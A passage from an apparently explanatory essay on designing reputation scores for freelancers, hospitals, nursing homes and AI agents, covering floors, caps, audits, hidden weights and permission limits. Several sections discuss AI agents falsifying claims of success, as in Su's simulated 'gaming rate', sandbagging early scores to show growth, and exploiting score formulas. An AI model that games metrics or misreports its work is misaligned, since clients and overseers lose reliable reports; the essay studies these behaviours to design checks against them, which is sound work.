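| eBay Top Rated Seller | At most 0.5% defects, 0.3% unresolved complaints and 3% late shipments; valid tracking for 95% of sales; 100 sales and $1,000 in a year; account open for 90 days | Excludes the seller from the status |
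| Fiverr Level 2 | Success score of 7; rating of 4.6; 90% response rate; 20 orders; 10 clients; $2,000 earned | Caps the freelancer at a lower level |
| Medicare hospital stars, 2026 | Safety above the lowest quarter of hospitals | Caps the hospital at four stars |
| Medicare hospital stars, from 2027 | Same | Deducts one star |

Hosts and sellers who miss the badge can still trade, so these exclusions are mild, but they can still cost them a lot of income. Airbnb boosts Superhosts in search results and says they earn 60 percent more than other hosts. That figure compares medians, so it includes any extra income better hosts would have earned without a badge.

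Fiverr requires freelancers to meet all six minimums for each level, so a freelancer's weakest metric determines their level. The minimums for Top Rated, the highest level, include a success score of 9, a rating of 4.7, 40 orders, 20 clients and $10,000 in earnings, and Fiverr also reviews each candidate by hand. The success score measures how well a freelancer handles orders and clients compared with other freelancers. If the score becomes critically low, Fiverr labels the account "low performance" and makes it less visible. Completion and on-time delivery no longer have separate minimums.

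The Medicare hospital rating allows a comparison of a cap with a deduction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the program, gives each hospital one to five stars based on five groups of measures: mortality, safety, readmissions, patient experience, and timely and effective care. Some hospitals received five stars despite ranking in the lowest quarter for safety. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) describes two rules against this, both limited to hospitals with at least three safety measures. In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter can get at most four stars. From 2027, it will lose one star unless it has only one.

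In 2026 the cap lowered the rating of 15 of 3,203 hospitals. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports that CMS calculated, on 2024 data, that the cap would have affected 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction 459. Either rule gives four stars to a hospital that would otherwise have five, but the deduction affects more hospitals because it also applies to those with two, three or four stars.

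Neither rule stops a hospital with poor safety from getting four stars. A cap is enough to reserve the top rating for hospitals without a serious weakness. If patients would refuse a hospital below some level of safety, they could identify it only if the system excluded it or capped its rating near the bottom of the scale. A deduction suits a weakness that clients will accept in return for other strengths, and its size should reflect how much they require in return.

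The safety rule's minimum sample exempts 844 of the 3,203 rated hospitals from both the cap and the deduction, because they have fewer than three safety measures. CMS says that hospitals generally can't choose which measures they collect data for. But an agent on a reputation platform often can choose its jobs, so it might avoid a floor by doing too few of the jobs that floor covers.

The safety floor is also relative. Roughly a quarter of the hospitals with a safety score will always be below it, even if every hospital becomes safe, and most would stay above it even if all of them became dangerous. A hospital can drop below it because others improved. A relative floor is easier to set because the designer doesn't need to know what level clients require, but it doesn't guarantee clients any particular level.

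### What eBay's stricter badge changed

In 2009 eBay replaced its Powerseller badge with the more demanding Top Rated Seller badge. The old badge required 98 percent positive feedback and an average of 4.6 out of 5 on detailed ratings. The new badge added limits on low ratings and buyer complaints. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to 4 percent.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compares changes across about 400 product categories, some of which the same rule affected more than others. The share of badged sellers who failed the new requirements ranged from under 10 percent to as much as 50 percent, depending on the category. The paper measures quality by positive reviews per transaction.

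The model predicts that making a badge harder to get attracts more new sellers at both ends of the quality range and fewer in the middle. The worst sellers gain because many decent sellers now lack the badge too, so buyers no longer take its absence as a sign of very poor quality and pay more to sellers without one. The best sellers gain because the badge now distinguishes them from average ones. Average sellers lose the badge and get lower prices.

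The price data fit this prediction. Over three months, sellers who never had a badge got prices about 3 percent higher, relative to the average for the same product, and sellers who kept theirs got about 5 percent more. Those who lost theirs got slightly less.

The evidence on quality is less complete. New sellers in the more affected categories were better on average, and this lasted through the first year. Quality clearly rose among the best fifth of new sellers. The estimates for the worst new sellers suggested a decline, as the model predicts, but were too uncertain to rule out no change. AEA's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), a summary of the published version, presents the entry of more very bad sellers as more certain than these estimates suggest.

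In the first six months, the only existing sellers who clearly improved were those who lost the badge and regained it within three months. This is partly circular, because sellers needed better numbers to regain the badge. Some may also have just been unlucky before. In the second half of the year, sellers who had kept their badge also improved more in the affected categories.

Hui and colleagues estimate that buyers gained about 2 percent, based on the difference between what auction winners were willing to pay and what they paid. The gain varied widely and was largest in categories where many sellers had been badged and where more sales had gone wrong. eBay also gave Top Rated Sellers a 20 percent discount on its fees and higher positions in search results, so the study measures the combined effect of a higher bar and a larger reward.

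A higher bar isn't always better. In an interview with the AEA, Hui gave the example of ride services such as Uber, where passengers don't need an outstanding driver. A low bar that removes only the worst drivers might serve them better.

### When effort stops at the floor

An agent has no reason to exceed a floor if exceeding it earns nothing. In the earlier example, the agent brought completion and accuracy exactly to their floors of 30 and put the rest of its effort into speed. An eBay director told Hui and colleagues that something similar had happened with the Powerseller badge. Powersellers got larger discounts for selling more, buyers already favored them, and they had little incentive to give great service.

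The system can remedy this by giving credit above the floor for the metrics where clients value further improvement, but the agent will still favor whichever of those metrics is easiest to raise, as it would under a plain average. Several tiers, like Fiverr's, also give agents something to aim for, but they can stop improving once they reach any one of them.

### When attention goes to cases near the line

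A pass mark can also affect whom an agent helps. In *Left Behind By Design* (2007; journal version 2010), Neal and Schanzenbach studied Chicago schools after reforms that judged them by how many pupils reached a set standard. A school gained most by helping pupils who were just short of the standard. Helping a pupil far below it would probably not change the count, nor would helping one who was sure to pass.

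Reading and math scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities. Moving the pass mark would therefore shift teachers' attention to different pupils rather than spread it evenly.

Response rates create the same incentive. Airbnb and Fiverr both count the share of messages answered within 24 hours. If a host has one unanswered message that is 23 hours old and another that is 25 hours old, only answering the newer one raises the response rate, so the host has a reason to answer it first even though the other client has waited longer. England's four-hour target gave hospitals a similar reason to favor patients who were close to the limit.

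For schools, the research center C-SAIL recommends replacing the pass mark with an index that has as many categories as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. A platform could likewise give full credit for a reply within an hour, less for one within a day and a little for one within three days, so that an agent still has a reason to answer a late message. However, the agent could then make up for some very late replies with quick ones, so the index would no longer guarantee every client an answer within a day.

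Rewarding growth has its own problems. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, growth measured as the difference between two independent measurements has an error with a standard deviation of about 7 points. An agent can also do badly at first to leave itself more room to grow, and an agent that is already excellent can show little growth.

### When agents can't reach the floor

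Some agents should leave. If clients need a success rate of 90 percent and an agent can't get above 70, the floor is working when that agent stops getting jobs. The loss comes from excluding agents that could have become good enough, or that were good enough but had bad luck. On eBay, sellers who lost their badge and didn't regain it within three months showed no clear improvement in the first six months.

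With a graded deduction, an agent still gains some score by improving a metric that stays below the floor. For the agent in the earlier example, a unit of effort adds 6.7 points to an equal-weight average if spent on speed and 3.3 if spent on accuracy. If the platform deducts k points from the score for each point a metric falls below 30, a unit spent on accuracy below the floor adds 3.3 + 10k, which is more than speed adds when k is above one third. With k at one half, the agent chooses (80, 30, 30), the same result as with a strict floor.

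The two rules differ if the agent can't get accuracy above 20. The strict floor then gives it a score of 0 whatever it does, while the graded rule deducts 5 points and still rewards every improvement up to 20.

With a graded deduction, however, a strong agent can again make up for a serious weakness. After a deduction of 10 points, the earlier agent with metrics of 100, 100 and 10 still scores 60, well above its rival with 45 on everything. The rival would come out ahead only if k were more than 1.25. A designer can combine the two rules by setting a strict floor at the level where the work becomes useless and applying a graded deduction between that level and the one clients would like.

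A platform can also add an easier tier for newcomers. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023) studies a field experiment in which a large online marketplace added a tier that was less demanding than its top one and depended less on a seller's history. Such a tier gives an attainable goal to new sellers and to those that have recovered from a bad period.

Easier certification can make the certificate less informative, though. *All that glitters is not gold* examines a large online labor market that stopped charging for its certification tests. More workers became certified and employers hired faster. But workers certified under the new policy were less likely to deliver high-quality work, and employers became less willing to prefer certified workers or pay them more. An easier tier may have a different effect, because it lowers the pass mark rather than removing a fee. Showing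 newcomers' badges separately from established ones would limit the damage, because clients could still tell which agents had met the higher standard.

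## Auditing the metrics that feed the score

A floor applies to the metric as the platform records it. An agent can raise the recorded number above the floor by doing better work or by falsifying the records, and falsifying may be cheaper. In a hypothetical example, an agent would have to spend $2,000 to reach a 90 percent completion rate honestly. Falsifying the records takes $100 of effort and carries a 10 percent risk of a $5,000 penalty, so its expected cost is $600.

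A stricter floor makes honesty less attractive. If meeting the floor honestly costs $2,000 at 90 percent and $4,000 at 95 percent, raising it from 90 to 95 doubles the cost of honesty, while falsifying still costs about $600. If the platform instead raises the risk of detection to 50 percent, falsifying costs $2,600, so honesty is cheaper with a floor of 90 percent but still more expensive with a floor of 95 percent.

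Floors also increase the reward for faking a single metric. Suppose an agent with scores of 100, 100 and 10 fakes an improvement from 10 to 30 on the third. Under an equal-weight average, it gains 6.7 points. With a floor of 30 on each metric, the same fake improvement raises its score from 0 to 76.7. A platform that adds floors therefore needs better checks than one that takes a plain average.

### Self-reported stars for nursing homes

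CMS, the agency behind the hospital stars, also gives US nursing homes one to five stars. Inspectors judge each home on site, but for years the homes reported their own staffing and most of their own quality measures, such as how many residents had fallen. A home started with its inspection stars, and its own reports could add or subtract up to two, so a home with three stars from inspectors could end up with five.

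*Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) uses data from 1,219 California homes to examine whether the self-reported improvements were real. An earlier version, *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (2016), gives more detail. Homes with three stars overall made a profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while homes with five made $16.88. For an average-sized home of 87 residents, that difference is about $200,000 a year, though better homes may be more profitable for reasons other than their ratings.

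Between 2009 and 2013, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 percent, and the share with four or five stars overall rose from 35 to 55 percent. Inspection stars stayed the same, but they are relative. Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services* notes that only the top 10 percent of homes in each state can get five. Inspection stars would have stayed flat even if every home had improved, so they don't show that the gains in quality measures were false.

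Patients' complaints to the state are better evidence. Among homes with five stars overall, those with three stars from inspectors averaged 4.1 complaints, and those with five averaged 2.4. Among homes with three inspection stars, those that reached five overall through self-reports averaged 4.1 complaints and those that stayed at three averaged 4.6, a difference small enough to be chance. In general, complaints varied with the inspection stars and not with the extra stars from self-reports. But homes with four inspection stars that rose to five overall had significantly fewer complaints than those that did not, so some self-reports did contain information. The researchers also counted complaints without weighing how serious they were.

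Han and colleagues identified 6 to 8.5 percent of the suspect homes as likely inflators. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison of complaints. They trained their model on "honest" homes, defined as those that had gained no stars from self-reports, and then flagged homes rated higher than the model predicted. This method could also flag a home that had earned its extra stars.

Federal auditors later tested one metric directly. They used hospital claims to identify serious falls that had put Medicare residents of nursing homes in hospital, then looked for each fall in the home's own assessments. Homes had left out 43 percent of them, according to *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a 2025 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Slides from LTCCC (2026), an advocacy group for nursing-home residents, put the total at 42,864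 falls between July 2022 and June 2023, so about 18,400 were missing.

The nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls. A floor on safety based on that metric would have favored the homes with the least complete reporting. The audit doesn't establish how many omissions were deliberate, but the published rates mislead someone choosing a home either way. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* describes the same problem among agencies that care for patients at home.

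### How many false claims get past several checks

Su proposes checking each claim of success in several ways. If K independent checks each catch a false claim with probability s, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − s)^K. Two checks that each catch 60 percent of false claims let through 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, and a third such check reduces this to 6.4 percent.

If both checks catch the same cases, however, the second adds nothing and 40 percent still escape. This could happen if they run the same tests, or if both are language models with the same blind spot. The overlap affects which checks a platform should buy. Suppose a check that catches 60 percent costs $1 and one that catches 80 percent costs $2. Two independent $1 checks let through 16 percent, while the $2 check lets through 20 percent. If the $1 checks overlap completely, they let through 40 percent. A platform can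 measure the overlap by planting 100 claims it knows to be false. About 16 should escape if the checks are independent.

Su presents (1 − s)^K as a limit on the *gaming rate*, defined as the share of claimed successes that are false. The proof doesn't support this, because it only bounds the chance that a given false claim goes undetected. Suppose agents submit 10 true claims and 90 false ones, and the platform catches half of the false ones. It accepts 55 claims, of which 45, or 82 percent, are false. Su's formula gives a limit of 50 percent. Undetected false claims make up 45 percent of all 100 claims, which is within that limit, but clients see only the accepted claims.

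If f is the share of claims that are false before checking and e is the chance that a false claim escapes, the share of accepted claims that are false is

f × e / (1 − f + f × e)

The result depends heavily on f, which the platform usually doesn't know:

| False claims before checking | Accepted claims that are false, one check at 0.6 | Accepted claims that are false, two independent checks at 0.6 |
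| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% |
| 90% | 78% | 59% |

Su also assumes that the penalty for a detected lie is at least as large as the gain from it. As with rechecks of finished tasks, a penalty equal to the gain is too small to deter lying if the checks catch fewer than half of false claims.

### Su's simulation

Su simulated agents working through streams of 3,000 tasks. The gaming rate was 0.333 under a fixed prompt with no checks and 0.115 under Su's full system, which combined verified bonuses, reviews on several metrics, graded permissions and a router that sent valuable tasks to stronger models. Su programmed the simulated agents' responses, so these figures don't measure the behavior of real agents.

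Su's results also provide little support for using several metrics. When Su removed the multi-metric review and kept everything else, the gaming rate rose only from 0.115 to 0.117. Without verification, it rose to 0.137.

Most of the fall in the gaming rate seems to have come from agents failing less often, which left them fewer failures to hide. Under the fixed prompt, agents failed 45.6 percent of tasks and got away with false claims on 73 percent of those failures. Under the full system, they failed 18.9 percent and got away with false claims on 61 percent. If the share of failures they got away with had stayed at 73 percent, the gaming rate would still have dropped to 0.138, and that drop is about nine tenths of the total fall.

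The reported rates also appear to be shares of all tasks, because they equal the claimed success rate minus the actual success rate. Su defines them as shares of claimed successes, which would make them about 38 and 12 percent.

### Hiding the weights

A platform could also make a score harder to game by not telling agents how much each metric will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood made a similar case for English hospitals. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this argument holds.

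In the model, an agent does two tasks for a principal. Some agents find the first task easier and others the second, and only the agent knows which kind it is. The principal wants balanced effort on both tasks. If the principal announces a formula that pays a fixed rate for each task, the agent puts too much effort into the easier one. Letting the agent choose from a menu of such formulas doesn't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks. The principal can instead flip a coin between a formula that weights the first task heavily and one that weights the second heavily, and reveal the result only after the agent has done the work.

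Suppose an agent has 10 hours. An hour of finishing tasks adds 10 points to one metric, and an hour of checking results adds 9 to another. One formula weights finishing at 80 percent and checking at 20 percent, and a second formula reverses the weights.

| Agent's choice | Score if finishing counts 80% | Score if checking counts 80% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 hours of finishing | 80 | 20 | 50 |
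| 5 hours of each | 49 | 46 | 47.5 |

An agent that dislikes risk may well accept the slightly lower average to avoid a score of 20. An agent that cares only about its average will still spend all 10 hours on finishing, as it would if the platform announced equal weights.

That is a serious limitation for AI agents, because standard training raises a system's average reward and gives it no particular reason to avoid risk. Tying access to work to the score can give it a reason. If an agent needs 45 points to get work, the balanced agent always qualifies and the specialist qualifies half the time. But if it needs 60, the balanced agent never qualifies and the specialist still does half the time, so random weights combined with a high cutoff would reward risk-taking.

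Hiding the weights also has a drawback when agents dislike risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that for any coin-flip scheme, some announced formula produces the same total effort with less risk to the agent, so the principal has to pay more to get more balanced effort. Hidden weights are more likely to be worth the extra pay when the agent only slightly prefers one task and is strongly averse to risk, and the principal badly needs effort on both tasks. They also work better when the metrics contain little noise, or when errors in the two metrics tend to occur together. If the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, an announced formula is always better.

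The comparison covers only formulas that are linear after the coin flip, so it doesn't show that hidden weights work better than published minimums. A minimum on each metric also forces an agent to work on both, without relying on chance.

### The case for publishing the formula

Agents can't work toward a goal they don't know about, so freelancers who don't know what a score rewards may waste effort or avoid work that would have been fine. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman studied a freelance platform that hid how it calculated ratings. Freelancers felt that the rating controlled them but couldn't work out what it required. Some experimented with ways to raise it, and others cut back their use of the platform.

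Keeping a formula secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Anyone can find the discrepancy between 75 and 89 in Stone's safety score because Stone published the formula. And the agents most likely to abuse a secret formula may still work it out. A developer with 50 agents can vary their behavior and see how their scores change, which a freelancer with one account can't do.

Most of these complaints don't apply to the scheme in the model, because the agent there knows both formulas and the odds, and only the result of the coin flip is hidden. A platform could publish two formulas and draw one after each scoring period. Agents would know what counts, though they could still object that their income depends partly on a draw. In the example, the balanced agent risks 3 points on the draw and the specialist risks 60.

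For most platforms, it makes more sense to publish the metrics, floors and weights, and to keep secret only which pieces of work they will check. This uncertainty deters agents that intend to cheat without harming honest ones.

### Random rechecks

Rechecking a random sample of finished tasks can verify other metrics as well as completion rates. A platform can compare recorded response times with the times on the actual messages, or ask a sample of reviewers to confirm that they hired the agent. The samples have to stay unpredictable because, as Su points out, audits that a gaming agent can predict are equivalent to no audits.

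The platform should change the score if correcting the errors would move many agents across a floor. Suppose a group of agents reports a completion rate of 94 percent, and the floor is 90 percent. If the platform rechecks 200 tasks the group reported as complete and finds 12 unfinished, the best estimate of the true rate is 88 percent, with a plausible range of 84 to 91. The platform should recheck more tasks before it acts. If it finds 60 unfinished out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 87 and just under 90, so the group is almost certainly below the floor. The platform should then stop counting unchecked claims when it decides whether the group meets the floor.

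### Records the agent doesn't control

CMS has started to add outside records to the nursing homes' own reports. In 2021, the inspector general warned that the homes' assessments might not accurately count residents on antipsychotic drugs, which can be dangerous for them. CMS (2025) responded by adding insurance claims to that measure. The new version entered the star ratings in January 2026, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System*. From January 2027, CMS will also combine the homes' reports of serious falls with claims data.

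Outside records also contain errors. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* reports that the new measure wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, whom the rules exclude, and that CMS planned a correction for April 2026. In Skilled Nursing News' *‘Little Opportunity to Prepare’* (2026), a nursing-home specialist objects that homes have very little control over how hospitals code a diagnosis, so their published rates could worsen even if residents don't fall more often.

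That objection is a reason to let agents dispute entries and to calculate the old and new versions of the metric side by side for a while, but it isn't a good reason to go back to self-reports alone. A floor set on self-reported data will usually need resetting too, because competent agents may suddenly appear to miss it.

The platform should take a sample of bad outcomes from an outside record and calculate what share of them each agent reported. If the agents with the best scores reported the smallest share, as in the audit of falls, the metric is rewarding agents for not reporting, and the platform should remove it from the score until it has a better source. If all agents omit about the same share, the platform may still be able to use the metric to rank them, but it can't use it to set an absolute minimum.

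### A metric kept in reserve

A *reserve metric* is one the platform measures but never uses in the score. Agents gain nothing by raising it, so the platform can use it to check whether a rise in the score reflects better work. Su similarly recommends a set of tasks whose outcomes the platform verifies but never uses to decide what an agent gets. Complaints to the state played roughly this role in the nursing-home study, although CMS already took some of them into account in its ratings.

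Suitable measures include the share of clients who hire the agent again, answers to a private survey, and an expert's grade for a few finished jobs. The measure should have a fixed scale. Inspection stars would be a poor choice, because they can't rise for all homes at once.

Suppose the average score on a platform rises from 70 to 80 in a year, while the share of clients who rehire the same agent stays at 40 percent. One year of this could have an innocent explanation, such as more new clients who need only one job. If the gap persists among similar clients and jobs, the platform should find out which metric drove the rise and reduce its weight or replace it. It should act sooner if the reserve metric falls.

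The platform can't use the reserve metric to reward or punish individual agents, or they will start to target it. If the metric is so informative that the platform wants to add it to the score, the platform needs to find another reserve metric first.

### Limits on what a high score unlocks

Checks will miss some false claims, so a platform should also limit the damage an agent can do with a score it didn't earn. In Su's design, an agent starts with permission only to read files and messages. It gains permission to send messages and run code by completing verified work, and loses permissions after a verified incident. It needs the principal's approval every time it spends money, signs something or deletes something, however good its record.

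*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a limit on payments between AI agents. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a payment can go through only along a chain of agents with enough unused trust between them. A bad review permanently uses up the trust behind that payment. If two honest agents each extend $10 of trust to a fraudster, the honest agents together can have at most $20 at risk, even if the fraudster opens thousands of accounts that praise each other. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. It depends on a starting group of honest accounts, and a fraudster can still earn more trust by behaving well for a while.

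A limit caps the loss but doesn't make honesty more profitable than falsifying. In the example at the start of this section, falsifying stops being profitable only if a high score is worth less than $600, and at that value no agent would spend $2,000 to earn one honestly.

Exemption from checks is a privilege that deserves particular caution. CMS (2026) announced that about 12 percent of nursing homes would initially qualify for a new kind of inspection, and a five-star overall rating is one of the conditions. According to EIN Presswire's *CMS announces national implementation of risk-based survey process for high-performing nursing homes*, these inspections take less time and fewer staff. A home's own reports can therefore help it qualify for lighter scrutiny. CMS partly protects against this by also requiring that a home have no recent citations for harm, and by still inspecting it at least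 every 15 months. A reputation platform should not reduce random rechecks for its top agents, because they have the most to lose from an honest record.

A platform can set the limit by hiring testers to fake a high score and recording what it costs them. If a score that costs $50 to fake unlocks a $600 advance payment, the platform should cut the advance or make faking more expensive. It should also randomly recheck the work of agents with and without a privilege and compare the results. If the privileged agents fail just as often on similar work, the score isn't a good guide to which agents are trustworthy, and the platform should withdraw the privilege until it is.
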